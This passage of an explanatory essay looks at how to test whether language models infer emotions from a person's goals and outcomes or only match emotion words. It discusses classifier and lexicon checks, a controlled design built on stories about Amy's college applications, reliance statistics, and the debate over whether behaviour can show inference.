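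A model trained on the original story may still recognise the plot of a paraphrase, so new stories are safer, and a program can write them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, which searches for new and difficult stories about what characters believe. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, scored only slightly above chance on its stories. Hu and colleagues also recommend models with public weights, because nobody can update them unnoticed between tests.

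### What do the checks on AIPsy-Affect show?

Keeman ran three existing programs on the finished scenes. VADER's scores mostly had the wrong sign for the intended emotions. On its scale from −1 to 1, the median was −0.45 for amazement and −0.19 for admiration, but slightly above zero for rage, grief and loathing. The strongly positive or negative words it found most often were "hand", "block" and "clean".

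By the NRC lexicon's count, emotion-linked words were slightly more common in the neutral scenes (7.1%) than in the emotional ones (6.0%). The lexicon also barely distinguished the eight emotions, because only the words it links to anger and trust differed in frequency across the eight, and only weakly.

These results are good evidence that the scenes contain no obvious emotion words. But a probe can pick up any word that happens to be more common in one set. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test for such words. For each word, it compares how often the word occurs with a given label with how often it would by chance:

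z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 0.5 when there are equal numbers of emotional and neutral scenes. The word "died" occurs eight times in Keeman's scenes. If all eight were in emotional scenes, z would be 0.5 / √(0.25 / 8), or about 2.8.

That would be convincing for a single word, but an experimenter has to test every word. With 1,000 words and a 1% overall risk of a false alarm, z must reach about 4.3. Even a word that occurs only in emotional scenes needs 19 occurrences to reach that threshold. The test therefore finds common giveaways but misses rare ones such as "urn". A classifier trained on averaged word meanings, like Barenholtz's, can combine many rare clues and would be a better check.

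Keeman's third program was the small classifier fine-tuned by Jochen Hartmann. It named the intended emotion in 82.5% of the keyword-rich texts but only 5.2% of the emotional scenes (10 of 192). It rated the milder scenes as less emotional than the main set but more emotional than the neutral versions.

The labels make the comparison between 5.2% and 82.5% unreliable. According to the classifier's model card, Hugging Face's *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, it chooses among six emotions and "neutral":

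| Intended emotion | Closest label |
|---|---|
| Rage | Anger |
| Terror | Fear |
| Grief | Sadness |
| Loathing | Disgust |
| Amazement | Surprise |
| Ecstasy | Joy |
| Admiration | None |
| Vigilance | None |

The 48 scenes about admiration and vigilance have no matching label, so under a strict comparison even a perfect classifier could get at most 75% right. Random guessing would then be right about 10.7% of the time, not the 14.3% that Keeman gives. The score on the keyword-rich texts is above 75%, so Keeman must have accepted a looser match for at least some of these scenes, but doesn't give the rule. A looser rule could, for example, count admiration as a kind of joy, as one model card on Hugging Face does.

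The label "neutral" causes a bigger problem, because it is never correct for an emotional scene. On average, the classifier gave these scenes a 0.44 probability of being emotional, which leaves about 0.56 for "neutral". It probably chose "neutral" for many of them, and each of those answers counted as a wrong emotion. A fairer score would ignore "neutral" and cover only the 144 scenes that have a matching label, where chance is 16.7%.

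The classifier's training data may also have given it an advantage on the keyword-rich texts. The model card lists tweets, Reddit comments, students' accounts of personal experiences and television dialogue, which are closer to the keyword-rich texts than to Keeman's stories. The classifier was right on 66% of its own evaluation texts, so the keyword-rich set seems to have been unusually easy for it. We therefore can't use the gap between 82.5% and 5.2% to measure how much the missing words matter.

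### A test that needs both the goal and the outcome

None of these controls rules out situation association. To rule it out, an experiment has to vary the goal while keeping the event the same, as in Gandhi and colleagues' stories about Amy's college applications. Adding an emotion word to such stories also tests for word matching.

The word can't describe Amy. If the text says that she is delighted, a sensible reader will believe it, whatever she wanted. The word should describe someone else whose mood has nothing to do with her news:

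> Amy has applied to two colleges, A and B. She hopes to go to A. Today B accepted her and A rejected her. In the next room, her brother is delighted with his new bicycle.

The question is whether Amy is pleased or disappointed with today's news. The correct answer is "disappointed", but a model that matches emotion words will answer "pleased". Varying the goal, the outcome and the brother's mood gives eight versions:

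| Amy wants | Accepted by | Brother is | Goal and outcome together (correct) | Word alone | Goal alone | Outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Delighted | Pleased | Pleased | Pleased | Pleased |
| A | A | Miserable | Pleased | Disappointed | Pleased | Pleased |
| A | B | Delighted | Disappointed | Pleased | Pleased | Disappointed |
| A | B | Miserable | Disappointed | Disappointed | Pleased | Disappointed |
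| B | A | Delighted | Disappointed | Pleased | Disappointed | Pleased |
| B | A | Miserable | Disappointed | Disappointed | Disappointed | Pleased |
| B | B | Delighted | Pleased | Pleased | Disappointed | Disappointed |
| B | B | Miserable | Pleased | Disappointed | Disappointed | Disappointed |
| **Accuracy** | | | **100%** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

The "goal alone" and "outcome alone" columns assume that the model associates college A with good news, perhaps because A is famous. Reversing that association would also give 50%, as would always answering "pleased". Combining the brother's mood with only the goal or only the outcome doesn't raise the score either. A model can score above 50% only by using the goal and the outcome together.

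Gardner and colleagues call a task a "competency problem" if no single feature of the text, such as one word, gives any information about the answer. Their example is the word "amazing", which usually indicates a positive film review but can also occur in a negative one. They show that if writers have even a slight tendency to pair a word with one label, the pairing becomes easier to detect as the dataset grows. Building all eight versions from the same few sentences avoids this problem, because every sentence occurs equally often with both answers.

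### Measuring reliance on the word

In four of the eight versions, the brother's mood agrees with how Amy should feel, and in the other four it conflicts. The difference in accuracy measures how much a model relies on the word:

reliance = accuracy when the word agrees − accuracy when it conflicts

Suppose that a model is right on 90 of 100 agreeing items and 70 of 100 conflicting ones. Its reliance is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The 95% margin of error is:

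1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.11

The true value is plausibly anywhere between 0.09 and 0.31, so the model relies on the word to some extent, but the test is too small to measure precisely how much. With 400 items of each kind, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.05.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. They may not be if the 200 items are 25 stories in eight versions each, because a model that gets one version of a story wrong may get others wrong for the same reason. A bootstrap can allow for this. The experimenter draws 25 stories at random from the 25, with repeats allowed, recalculates the reliance, and does this thousands of times to see how much the result varies.

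A reliance of zero doesn't show that a model infers emotions, as three extreme cases make clear:

| How the model answers | Accuracy when the word agrees | Accuracy when the word conflicts | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the word | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Always combines goal and outcome | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Results should therefore include accuracy on both agreeing and conflicting items. If we assume that on each item a model either follows the word, combines goal and outcome, or guesses, we can estimate how often it does each. A model with 90% accuracy on agreeing items and 70% on conflicting items would follow the word on 20% of items, combine goal and outcome on 60%, and guess on 20%. On agreeing items, the first two strategies give the right answer and so do half of the guesses, which makes 90%. On conflicting items, following the word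 gives the wrong answer, so accuracy falls to 70%. Real models may mix these strategies within a single answer, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used this kind of measure on systems that answer questions about a text. They split the test questions by whether a known shortcut would solve them, and measured how much lower accuracy was on the questions it would not solve. They express this drop as a share of the higher accuracy, which would give 22% in our example.

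They also compared this measure with the more common check of testing a model on a dataset from another source. For two of the five datasets they tried, the models' ranking had little to do with how much the models relied on shortcuts. One reason is that datasets from different sources can contain the same shortcuts. A classifier that does well on two collections of labelled comments may likewise be matching emotion words in both.

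### Adding a neutral word

Reliance doesn't show whether the emotional word helps when it agrees with the situation, harms when it conflicts, or both. A third group of items can show this by giving the brother no emotion, for example by saying that he is repairing his bicycle. If the model in our example scored 80% on these items, an agreeing word would raise accuracy by ten points and a conflicting word would lower it by ten. If it scored 90%, a conflicting word would lower accuracy and an agreeing word would have no effect.

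A word can also affect a model without changing its answer. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, showed this with an adaptation of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Wang's prompts gave a familiar word a new meaning, for example by defining "doctor" as "forest", and then asked for a word related to "doctor". Under the definition, "forest" is a better answer than "hospital". A neutral version used a word such as "class" in place of "doctor". Wang then measured how strongly the model preferred the correct word:

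margin = log P(correct word) − log P(tempting wrong word)

For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, the margin was about 16.6 in the neutral versions and 8.0 when the word was "doctor". The model preferred "forest" in both cases, so counting correct answers would show no difference, but the usual meaning of "doctor" halved the margin. The average margin was lower with the familiar word in all 11 open models that Wang tested. In Amy's test, the margin would compare the probabilities of "disappointed" and "pleased". Researchers can calculate it only for models whose answer probabilities are available.

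### The name-matching loophole

As in the original stories, a model can get all eight versions right just by comparing the name of the college Amy wants with the name of the one that accepts her.

Paraphrasing the goal prevents this shortcut. The text can say that Amy wants to keep living with her grandmother, that college A is a ten-minute walk from their house, and that college B is in another country. A model then has to work out which college suits her to answer correctly. The experimenter can also reverse some of the goals, so that Amy hopes A will reject her because her parents would make her go there if it accepted her. If half the stories have reversed goals, matching names gives 50% accuracy.

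The paraphrased stories are harder, and a model could fail them for reasons unrelated to emotion. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about the popcorn story, which a model will fail if it doesn't connect transparent plastic with seeing what is inside, however well it understands beliefs. They recommend control conditions for such extra demands. In Amy's case, the control could be a separate question about which college would let her stay with her grandmother. If a model answers that correctly but gets her feelings wrong, its difficulty is in inferring her emotion from her goal and the outcome.

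### Can behaviour alone show that a model infers?

A model that passes all of these tests, with new stories, paraphrased goals and misleading words, could be inferring Amy's feelings, or it could have learned an association rich enough to give the right answer every time. Researchers who study theory of mind disagree about whether any set of answers could distinguish the two.

Hu and colleagues think that most tests check only whether a model's answers match people's, when they should check whether the model uses the same computation as people. They give the example of a program that looks up every product in a table. It gives correct answers without multiplying, and someone can add the missing entry each time it fails. They also imagine a robot that raises an arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Without recognising itself, the robot would pass the mirror test, in which a child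 or an animal shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own forehead.

On this view, good results on Amy's stories are necessary but not sufficient. Sun and colleagues are similarly cautious about their experiment with swapped interpretations of an event. They write that a model is sensitive to appraisals if its ratings shift in the same direction as people's, but that such a shift doesn't prove causal reasoning.

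The opposing view gives more weight to results. Gandhi and colleagues concluded from the answers they collected that the models seem to have "a conceptual understanding" of human emotions and can reason about them. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that because reasoning models often reach the same results as deduction, their written steps may express reasoning that really takes place in the underlying computation. It does not claim to prove this.

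*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dilemma that the psychologist Michal Kosinski posed. We must either accept that models that pass the standard tests of theory of mind have it, or doubt the tests. Hu and colleagues' robot suggests a third possibility, that a test can be informative about children, who have no ready-made rule for red dots, but not about a machine that has one.

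The lookup table objection is strong when a test is small and public, because a model could have seen every item. It weakens as the stories vary more. A table for Amy's test needs only eight entries, but a story with 20 independent facts, each with two possible values, has more than a million versions. No table could list every goal a person might have. If a model does well on goals nobody has written about, it must have learned something general, such as the rule that people are disappointed when they don't get what they want.

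The two sides would then disagree about whether to call this inference. Someone who judges by results can say that people may do little more, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have rival accounts of how people read minds, including one in which observers link visible features directly to mental states. Someone who judges by computation will still ask whether the model represents Amy's goal as hers and uses it to reach the answer. Testing the model on more stories can't settle this if a general rule and an inference from her goal predict the same answer to every story.
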